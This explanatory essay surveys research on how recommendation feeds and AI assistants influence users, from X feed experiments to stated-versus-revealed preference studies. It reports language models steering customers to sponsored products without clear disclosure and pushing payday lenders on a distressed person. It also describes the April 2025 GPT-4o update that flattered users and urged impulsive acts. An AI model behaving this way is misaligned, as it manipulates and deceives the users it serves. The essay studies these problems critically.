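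The main finding therefore holds for a largely new set of models, but the exact rates are less certain. Both studies used another language model as a judge to classify some or all of the replies. When Maier and colleagues gave the same replies from the open models to three different judges, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. In an early attempt, they set the length limit for the judge's answer too low and measured a rate of 4.7%.

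One reported match between the studies is doubtful because the two figures appear to be on different scales. Maier and colleagues fitted a statistical model to GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations and compared its baseline value of 0.81 with the original study's 0.86. Their figure is in log-odds, and corresponds to a probability of about 69%. The original figures appear to be probabilities, since they all lie between 0 and 1, and Claude 4.5 Opus has a value of zero where it almost never favoured the sponsor, whereas zero on a log-odds scale would mean 50%.

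With a 1% commission, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of customers with $500 and 93% of customers with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% made little difference. The model seems to have responded more to whether the customer could afford the fare than to how much the company would earn. But the sponsored flight cost twice as much as a comparable one, so even rich customers gained nothing by choosing it.

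In another test, the customer had already asked to book a particular airline. The ten open models brought up a sponsored alternative in 42% of trials, and when they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly 72% of the time. In the test with the worst results, a person in financial distress asked for help from a model instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high cost. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search, so they include a few replies that warned against the lenders.

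Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence for flight customers. When the customer asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open models and zero for the two OpenAI models. The request for the cheapest flight may have caused most of this reduction, although the paper's title credits the table. A similar request without the table reduced the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%, respectively.

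This defence works because the customer can state what she wants in one short rule. Someone looking for a novel usually can't, which is partly why she asks for a recommendation. The flight studies also had no human customers, so they show what assistants recommend but not what people would buy. Most of the newer models in the original study rarely hid the price, so many travellers would presumably have noticed that one flight cost twice as much as the other.

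### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT. In February it began testing them in the United States with adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. Maier and colleagues cite reports that the pilot reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks.

*Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes advertisements that are labelled, separate from the answer and related to the subject of the conversation. OpenAI says they do not influence the answers. A user who asks for a dinner recipe might see the usual recipe with an advertisement for a grocery delivery service below it.

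This differs from the persuasion conditions in the book experiment, where the assistant itself argued for the sponsored product and against its rivals. It also differs from *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study in which language models worked personalised advertisements into their answers. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the closest condition in the book experiment is chat with placement, in which 26.8% chose a sponsored book. The match is still loose, because the sponsored book was one of the assistant's own recommendations and carried no label. The 61.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of the effect of ChatGPT's advertisements. Separate advertisements may well have small effects, as television advertisements usually do.

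The 55.5% figure doesn't show that ChatGPT's labels are useless either, because the label in the book experiment sat beside a sales pitch that the assistant had written. If ChatGPT's answer really is independent, a user who ignores the labelled advertisement loses nothing, and the answer may help her judge the product.

So it matters a lot whether the answers are independent of advertising, and outsiders can't confirm that by looking at the page. They could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a company starts advertising, and compare any change in how it describes that company with changes for similar companies that don't advertise. Comparing accounts that show ads with accounts that don't would be less informative, because if advertising revenue had affected how OpenAI trained the model, both would give the same biased answers.

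## Field experiments on social media feeds

A social media feed selects what its users read several times a day, often for years, so it has many more chances to change them than a chatbot that sells them one book. But it may change them very little if it mostly shows them posts that suit opinions they already hold. To measure how much feeds change people, researchers have altered the feeds of randomly chosen users and compared those users with others.

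### Switching the algorithm off

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* that the change altered the political content users saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments on the two platforms limited reshares, moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed or removed political advertisements. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that these also had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

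These results show only that removing a feed algorithm for a while doesn't undo any influence it has already had. The algorithm may have shaped people's opinions earlier, rather than only serving the opinions they already had. Suppose the streaming viewer acquired a taste for crime drama from her service's home screen. If an experimenter replaced the home screen with an alphabetical list, she would probably still look for crime dramas. The experimenter would see no change in her taste and might wrongly conclude that the home screen had never affected it.

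### Switching the algorithm on

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching feeds on X in both directions, without the company's involvement. Users could choose between two feeds. The "Following" feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic "For you" feed reordered these posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts.

The survey company YouGov recruited US-based people who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed surveys before and after the experiment. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% were using the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About half of each starting group therefore switched feeds.

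| Result after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Average share of policy priorities that are typical of Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
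| Follows at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

In every row, users who switched the algorithm on differed significantly from those who kept the chronological feed. No row shows a significant difference between users who switched the algorithm off and those who kept it on.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which guards against selecting a few chance results. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off moved the index by only 0.02 standard deviations. The group that had it switched off was three times as large as the other, so this estimate is precise enough to rule out a full reversal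 of the effect of switching it on. Neither switch detectably changed people's partisanship or their *affective polarisation* (hostility towards the opposing party).

The sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably, but the effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The algorithm may therefore have worked mainly on people who were already receptive, as Doctorow says of targeted advertising. Even so, the random assignment shows that these people would have held somewhat different views without the algorithm.

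The question about policy priorities comes closest to detecting a preference shift, because everyone ranked the same issues in a survey outside X. But it can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in beliefs. A user who reads more posts about violent crime may rank crime higher because he cares more about it, or because he now thinks there is more of it.

### The accounts people keep

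Gauthier and colleagues think the effects are lopsided because people keep following accounts that the algorithm introduced to them. Some participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 22% in the chronological one, while news organisations wrote 11% and 27% respectively. The algorithm also favoured conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who had just switched it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. When established users of the algorithm switched it off, they kept following much the same kinds of account.

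The chronological feed showed only posts from followed accounts, so a change in whom people followed would change that feed too. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people assigned to switch the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people assigned to keep it off. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

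This mechanism could explain why the Meta experiment found no political effect, since users there also kept the accounts they had followed under the algorithm. It may also explain why leaving a platform can have an effect when switching off its algorithm does not, because people who leave lose contact with the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised.

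However, no participant switched the algorithm on and later switched it off again, so Gauthier and colleagues rely on the behaviour of people who had used the algorithm before the study began to infer that the new opinions would last. The table gives this inference some support, because seven weeks brought newly exposed users close to the established ones on all three political questions. But new follows probably don't explain the whole change in opinion. The share of users who followed any conservative account rose by only 3.7 points, half the rise in the share who lacked a positive view of Zelensky. Posts that the algorithm inserted directly may have caused much of the change.

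### Whether chronological users are a special case

The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default, so they may differ from other users. They were slightly older on average, more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news (73% against 68%). If such people respond more strongly to new political content, switching the algorithm on would affect them more than switching it off affects other users, even if the accounts people followed had no effect.

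Gauthier and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they reweighted each group to match the other's social and demographic make-up, and the results held. Second, they used people's characteristics to predict who would have chosen the chronological feed. People's responses varied with the feed they had been using, but not with their predicted chance of choosing the chronological one.

These checks cover only what the survey measured. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who like to control what they see might both choose the chronological feed and react differently to the algorithm. The finding that the algorithm changed these users' opinions would still hold, because chance decided which of them switched. But such a difference would undermine the explanation of why switching the algorithm off had no effect, and it would make the 0.12 a poor guide to how the algorithm affected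 the other 76% when they first used it.

### A list of follows as evidence of what people want

On X, the accounts a user follows partly reflect what an earlier algorithm showed her. A developer who distrusts clicks might still train a feed on follows, because following an account is deliberate and she can undo it at any time, which makes follows seem like a free statement of what she wants to read. A system trained this way would treat some of the earlier algorithm's influence as her own choice, and that influence could persist even if the company replaced the algorithm with a better one.

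The chronological feed has the same weakness if researchers use it as the inactive option that Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence requires. If the algorithm has already helped choose which accounts fill that feed, a comparison with it will understate the algorithm's influence.

The follows may still have authority, because a user may be glad that the algorithm introduced her to an activist, just as Hayek was glad to have discovered Jane Austen. X could test this by recording which follows began with an algorithmic recommendation and asking users a year later which of those accounts they would choose again. Their answers would be more informative than their not having unfollowed anyone, because a user who has lost interest in an account can scroll past its posts.

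### Moving hostile posts

Switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's exposure to one kind of post. They wrote a browser extension that intercepted X's algorithmic feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four.

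The ten-day experiment ran in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and inserted extra ones into others'. Each group had its own control group with ordinary feeds.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The margins of error are wide, and the first effect could be as small as 0.2 degrees or as large as 4.1. That effect also took a drastic intervention, which removed 91% of the hostile posts people would otherwise have seen.

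Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while reading, but the final survey detected no difference in emotions. Most participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X, so they were unlikely to have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Their responses also mean that people's feelings towards their opponents can change without their noticing the cause.

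X would have an influence incentive only if making people more hostile increased their engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on visits, time on the site, reposts or likes. Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than moderate political ones, although both kinds got more than other posts. An algorithm could therefore make people more hostile as a side effect of promoting politics, even if the hostility doesn't increase engagement.

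The engagement result is far from conclusive, however. People shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group. A drop of more than a third would matter to a company, but in an experiment this small it could be due to chance. The Decoder reported that this group also spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

### Six months with other algorithms

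Stray and colleagues used the same method for longer and on more platforms. They held a competition for feed algorithms that might improve relations between opposing groups, chose three entries and added two of their own. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they tested the five algorithms in an experiment with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, about 2,700 of whom were in a control group.

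Two of the algorithms moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of them also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both sides would find valuable. The fifth inserted news from 95 credible sources with a range of political leanings.

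On average, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's experiment, but that figure is for warmth towards the other party alone. Participants in Stray's experiment also cooled towards their own party, which accounts for part of the narrowing, so their warmth towards the other party rose by less than 1.5 degrees.

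The effect is small enough to need confirmation. It appeared in one of about ten main outcomes, and the algorithms had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for partisan violence. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropping out had biased the comparison. On the other hand, the extension worked only on desktop computers, so it did not change what participants read on their phones.

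The algorithms cut the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team could not explain this pattern when it announced the results in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. The increase on X suggests that its usual feed was not holding people's attention as well as it could, so a company may sometimes be able to reduce hostility without losing engagement.

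Users' reports of good and bad experiences on the platforms worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations on average, mainly because of the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes. Yet adding news produced the largest estimated fall in polarisation. A system that learned from users' satisfaction might therefore remove news that a system designed to reduce polarisation would keep.

Stray and colleagues chose most of these algorithms because they might change people's attitudes, so they were trying to influence users too. Many people would approve of the intended changes, as they would approve of a trainer that nudges Diana off her couch. But that approval depends on a judgment about what makes politics healthier, which nobody can infer from users' existing preferences.

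### Changing what people think others believe

Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build feeds, so William Brady and colleagues could compare complete algorithms there without a browser extension. They recruited 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). For eight weeks around the 2024 election, each user had one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another was chronological. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often, and more to constructive discussion.

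*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* found that an engagement-based feed contained more moral outrage and political content than a chronological one, by up to about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users of the engagement-based feed came to think that people in their network were more hostile to the other party, but they did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. Reading notes on the paper also report no detected change in how extreme users' views on political issues were.

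The clearest effect of this feed was therefore on users' beliefs about other people. A survey of only users' own opinions would have missed it. Such beliefs could affect preferences later. For example, someone who thinks her friends despise the other party could start to despise it herself, but eight weeks may be too short for that to happen.

After the election, users of the diversified feed also enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based one did. This fits the earlier audit of Twitter, in which users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected for them. Engagement can be a poor guide to what most people enjoy, perhaps partly because an algorithm that learns from total engagement lets a small minority's reactions influence what everyone else sees. Only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with toxic content, and the most active 5% accounted for three quarters of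 that engagement.

### Beyond seven weeks or six months

None of these experiments shows how long the changes last. Piccardi's final survey came the day after the experiment ended, and Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, notes that nobody yet knows whether the effects persist. A shift of two degrees might fade within a week, or it might grow if the feed stayed altered for years. Brand preferences can take decades to adjust after people move, so a small effect in the first few months is weak evidence of how large the eventual effect would be.

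Most participants also had plenty of political experience before the experiments began. The average age in the X study was about 50, and people that age likely formed many opinions before joining any social network. The results may not apply to teenagers who first learn about politics from a feed, or to other platforms and other years. Gauthier and colleagues tested X about a year before its owner, Elon Musk, publicly endorsed Trump, and a platform can change its algorithm at any time without notice.

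The surveys recorded people's opinions after their feeds changed, but not whether they would stand by those opinions once they knew how the feeds had affected them. Salvi and colleagues told their book buyers how they had been influenced and let them reconsider. Doing the same in the feed experiments would help show whether the new political opinions were reflective preferences, though participants might keep an opinion just because they disliked being told that an algorithm had influenced it.

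Even a much longer experiment of this kind would miss influence that reaches everyone on a platform. Journalists and politicians may write the posts that an algorithm rewards, and users with chronological feeds read those posts too and talk to friends whose feeds are algorithmic. If the algorithm has changed the opinions of both groups, a comparison between them will not detect it.

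## Studies that compare what people choose with what they say they want

Even if a feed doesn't change its users' opinions, it can serve them badly by showing them what they react to instead of what they would rather read. To find out whether this happens, researchers have recorded what people do and asked the same people what they want.

### Twenty tweets from two timelines

Smitha Milli and colleagues made this comparison in a February 2023 audit of Twitter, reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants read both sets shuffled together and answered the same questions about every tweet, including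 whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The chronological tweets control for people's own choice of accounts, since someone who follows angry people will see anger in both sets. But even if the algorithm picks the angrier tweets from those accounts, they may be the ones that person would have picked. Asking people whether they want to see the tweets tests that possibility. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones.

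| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (both +0.24), and they made readers feel worse about the other side (−0.17). Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm's tweets to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep users coming back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

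In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Judged by their behaviour, users preferred the algorithm's feed. When asked, they only slightly preferred the tweets it chose, and they wanted its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order.

The result has some weaknesses. Participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. Considering twenty tweets one by one for a paid survey is unlike scrolling, and some people may have been embarrassed to say they wanted more angry political tweets. GPT-4's separate labels of the tweets' content showed much the same pattern of anger and hostility, but there is no such check on what people said they wanted.

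### Ranking by the answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third timeline. For each person, they scored roughly twenty tweets, giving a tweet 1 if the person wanted tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want them, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those the algorithm selected.

Almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked her own side. A Democrat would see fewer Republicans insulting Democrats, but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans. Ranking by stated preference could therefore strengthen echo chambers. In earlier research on Facebook, however, ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may favour their own party on reflection as well as on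 impulse.

The pool of twenty tweets was small, and the engagement algorithm had chosen half of it. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they reduced hostility without making the timeline more one-sided. But a designer who adds that rule combines the users' answers with her own judgment of what is good for politics.

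Rating tweets separately also fails to capture preferences about the mix of tweets in a feed. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* judged a feed as a whole, weighing the balance of perspectives in it. Someone who wants two opposing views in every ten posts can't express that by answering yes or no to each post.

Nobody used the third timeline. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment in which people did receive recommendations, based on either what they actually wanted or what they ideally wanted to want. People were more likely to choose the first kind of recommendation, and they enjoyed those items more. Yet they thought the second kind made better use of their time and left them better off, and they were more willing to pay for that service and use it again. People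 enjoyed the items they later thought less worthwhile, so the disagreement is not simply between what they said and what they did.

### Replies to posts that people disagree with

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests one way that engagement can mislead an algorithm. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security, and a language model labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers correlated each person's ranking of the values with how prominent the values were in different sets of posts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders matched, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

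Posts from the accounts users followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302. Among those posts, the algorithm amplified values that correlated negatively with users' own (−0.150). The gap was larger for Democrats.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
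| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but their replies didn't follow their values in the same way. X's 2023 formula weighted replies far more heavily than likes. Epstein and colleagues therefore propose a loop in which a user argues with a post, the software counts her reply as interest and shows her similar posts, and she argues with those too.

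They did not test this loop experimentally, and their evidence about replies is thin. Only 6.8% of the 961 recorded reactions from 149 people were replies, which suggests about 65 replies. They also did not measure whether the replies were angry. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.199) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.037).

Comments by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, support this explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds. He said the company had recently multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for friends' posts, and that this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

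A clash between a post and a user's values doesn't prove that the user would rather not have seen it. Someone who values tolerance may want to know what an intolerant politician has announced, and may be glad to have argued with him. Milli's question about each tweet measures more directly whether users wanted to see it, so the Twitter audit and the X study together are more convincing than the X study alone.

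Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users set the weight of each value and reordered their feeds to match. The new order was almost unrelated to the engagement ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. This shows how much the choice of signal affects the order of a feed, but not which feed people would be happier with after a month. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds of this kind could become echo chambers.

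### Paying to use an app less

People sometimes take steps to restrain their own behaviour, which is stronger evidence of a conflict than a complaint in a survey. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which use today increases use later, and self-control problems, in which people use more than they had planned. They tested the two parts separately:

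- To test for habit formation, they paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group.
- To test for self-control problems, they let some participants set daily time limits that took effect the next day. Nobody had to set one, but 89% did, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants would pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks.

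A perfectly consistent person would not pay for a limit, because she could stop without one. The limits resemble the breaks that help users in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model, except that here real people chose them in advance. Setting a limit is also behaviour, so an observer who relied only on revealed preferences would still have to decide whether setting a limit on Monday or trying to get past it on Tuesday night shows what a person wants.

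Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 for 13%. A company that subtracted 31% from everyone's watching time would therefore correct some users far too much and others far too little.

The estimate also includes web browsing, which many people would not call social media. The data came from volunteers in the first year of the pandemic, before short videos became so common. The researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, so a limit hidden in a settings menu would probably have had less effect. In their model, a person's earlier plan is what they really want. This is a normative assumption, although the payments for limits give it some support.

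People can use something too much and still benefit from it. Allcott and colleagues estimate the total loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year for American users, while estimates of the benefit from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. But such estimates may be misleading for a different reason.

### Wanting everyone to leave

Suppose a student who has no problem with self-control would want $40 to give up Instagram for a month while her classmates kept using it, because she would miss out on their plans. She might also pay $15 to have everyone, including herself, give it up. These answers are consistent because she would prefer that nobody on campus used Instagram, but would rather use it than be the only one who doesn't.

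The standard way to value a product takes other people's use as given, so it leaves out the harm to people who don't use the product. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, devised a measure that includes this harm. In experiments where college students made choices with real stakes, TikTok and Instagram had positive value by the standard measure but negative value by the new one. In other words, many of the students were using platforms they would have paid to leave, provided everyone else left too.

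College students may depend unusually heavily on what their friends use, so the result may not hold for a retired person who watches cookery videos. But the mechanism is more general. Bursztyn and colleagues also give the example of luxury brands, which people may buy because not owning them suggests low status, much as Rousseau's household bought its carriage.

The platform has changed the student's options. Her daily use is good evidence of how she ranks the options she has, but a campus without Instagram is not one of them. A survey that asks whether she wants to keep her account will also miss the trap, because she does want to keep it. Researchers have to ask what she would like everyone to do.

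### Two bets in two different orders

What people say they want can depend on how someone asks. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed this with pairs of bets.

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | 1% | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | 67% | $2 | $3.94 |

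In one experiment, 173 students saw several pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each for. If both answers came from a fixed value for each bet, the bet a student chose should also have had the higher price. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Few made the opposite reversal, so carelessness can't explain the pattern.

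Lichtenstein and Slovic explain these reversals by how people set a price. People start from the prize and adjust down for the chance of losing, but not far enough, so a $16 prize leads to a high price. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and the probabilities matter more. Reversals were less common when the researchers asked other students what they would pay for a bet instead of what they would sell it for.

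Many answers still reversed when fourteen students played for real rather than imaginary money, even after careful instructions and repeated chances to change their answers. One student chose the safe bet over the long shot three times, but priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at between 500 and 650. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of an interview with him afterwards, he says at the start that he is satisfied with both his bids and his choices. Their later paper, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reports reversals among gamblers in Las Vegas as well.

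A streaming service could have the same problem. A viewer may pick a comedy over a documentary when the service asks which she wants to watch tonight, but rate the documentary higher when it asks her to score each out of ten. Both answers may be equally sincere, and it isn't obvious which one to train on.

### Agreement on a word

Asking people to explain themselves makes their answers less dependent on the format but harder to combine. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short written answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI language model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common wish, at 49%, and no other value exceeded 23%.

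Most of those who wanted truthfulness used words like "factual" or "accurate" without explaining them. Among the rest, some wanted expert consensus and reliable sources, others wanted every side of a question so that they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular claims that they thought others were suppressing. Suppose two of these people ask about a diet that most doctors reject, and one wants the doctors' verdict while the other wants to hear from the diet's defenders. An assistant that treated "be truthful" as if it meant the same thing to everyone would disappoint at least one of them.

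Respondents disagreed on some subjects, including whether an AI should seem human. Of those who mentioned this, 57% were in favour and 33% against. Some also attached conditions, such as that an assistant should never sound human unless the user requests it. A single comparison between two answers can't record such conditions. Of all respondents, 18% objected to an AI that pushes a position or tries to influence its users.

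These answers should be treated with the same caution as clicks. Respondents spent a median of 13 minutes on the whole survey, so they probably wrote down whatever came to mind first. Two people who sorted a sample of the answers into categories agreed only moderately. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also infer that current training is failing to identify what people want, because language models still state falsehoods, but a company can know that its users want accuracy and be unable to provide it.

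### Choosing a signal, or mixing them

Netflix has used both kinds of signal. According to Gorman and Armstrong, the Netflix Prize for better recommendations relied on customers' ratings of DVDs. Netflix later found engagement more useful for its business and eventually moved to retention, meaning whether customers keep subscribing. These changes show which signals served the company's goals, but not that ratings were a worse guide to what customers valued.

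Retention has an advantage over watching time, since a subscriber faces less temptation when deciding whether to renew than when the next episode is about to start. The experiment on ideal preferences suggests that people return to services that help them do what they approve of. But they also return out of habit or because all their friends are there, and retention data don't distinguish these customers from satisfied ones.

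Most platforms can now use both what users choose and what they say they want. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies already predict how users would answer surveys about individual posts and use those predictions in ranking, and that this can improve retention. Whether combining the two signals is more accurate than using either alone depends on where the errors come from.

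| Source of error | Engagement | Stated preferences | Can combining help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Counts it as preference | Often leave it out | Yes |
| Arguing with a post | Counts it as interest | Let the user say she didn't want it | Yes |
| Wanting to look good | Affects private viewing less | Favour respectable answers | Yes |
| Wording and format | Does not depend on a survey's wording | Can reverse a ranking | Partly |
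| Other people's use | Counts fear of missing out as enjoyment | Miss it unless the question covers everyone | No |
| Earlier influence by the service | Includes it | Can include it | No |

Suppose a documentary is worth 5 to a viewer and a crime drama is worth 4. Cliffhangers add 3 to the crime drama's engagement score, so the documentary scores 5 and the crime drama 7. On a questionnaire, she rates the documentary 8 instead of 5 because she wants to seem serious, and rates the crime drama 4. Averaging the two measures gives 6.5 for the documentary and 5.5 for the crime drama, which is the correct order. Engagement alone would put the crime drama first.

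It does so only because the errors happen to offset each other. If she answered more honestly and overrated the documentary by only 0.5, it would average 5.25 and the crime drama 5.5, so the crime drama would come first. The mixture would become less accurate even though her questionnaire answers had improved. A company therefore needs to know how large each error is before it can choose the weights, and it can't learn that from the two scores alone. If it chooses whichever weights keep the most subscribers, it is still relying on behaviour to settle the question.

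Mixing the two signals also doesn't correct for an influence that affects both equally. If two months of promotion add 2 to the crime drama in her viewing and in her original answers, the averages become 6.5 and 7.5, with the crime drama now ahead. Its two scores rise from 7 and 4 to 9 and 6. They are still 3 points apart, so the company can't detect the change by comparing them. It also can't determine from either score whether those 2 points are an error to remove or a taste she would be glad to have acquired.

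## Evidence from assistants trained on users' approval

A feed can only choose among posts other people have written. An assistant such as ChatGPT writes its reply for one user, may remember her earlier conversations, and often advises her about her life. If she approves of the advice, the company can train the assistant to give more advice like it.

### How approval becomes training data

ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that these ratings can be used in training as one of several reward signals, alongside others such as correctness and safety. The weight of each signal affects how the trained assistant behaves.

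Too much weight on approval can produce *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the cost of accuracy or their interests. Suppose a man says he skipped his sister's wedding to watch a football final, and asks whether he was wrong. A candid reply that he owes her an apology scores 8 for helpfulness and 5 for approval. A flattering reply that he did what was right for him scores 6 and 9. If approval has 10% of the weight and helpfulness has the rest, the candid reply scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. If approval has 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

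### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and feedback. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. So the clicks were probably one of several causes.

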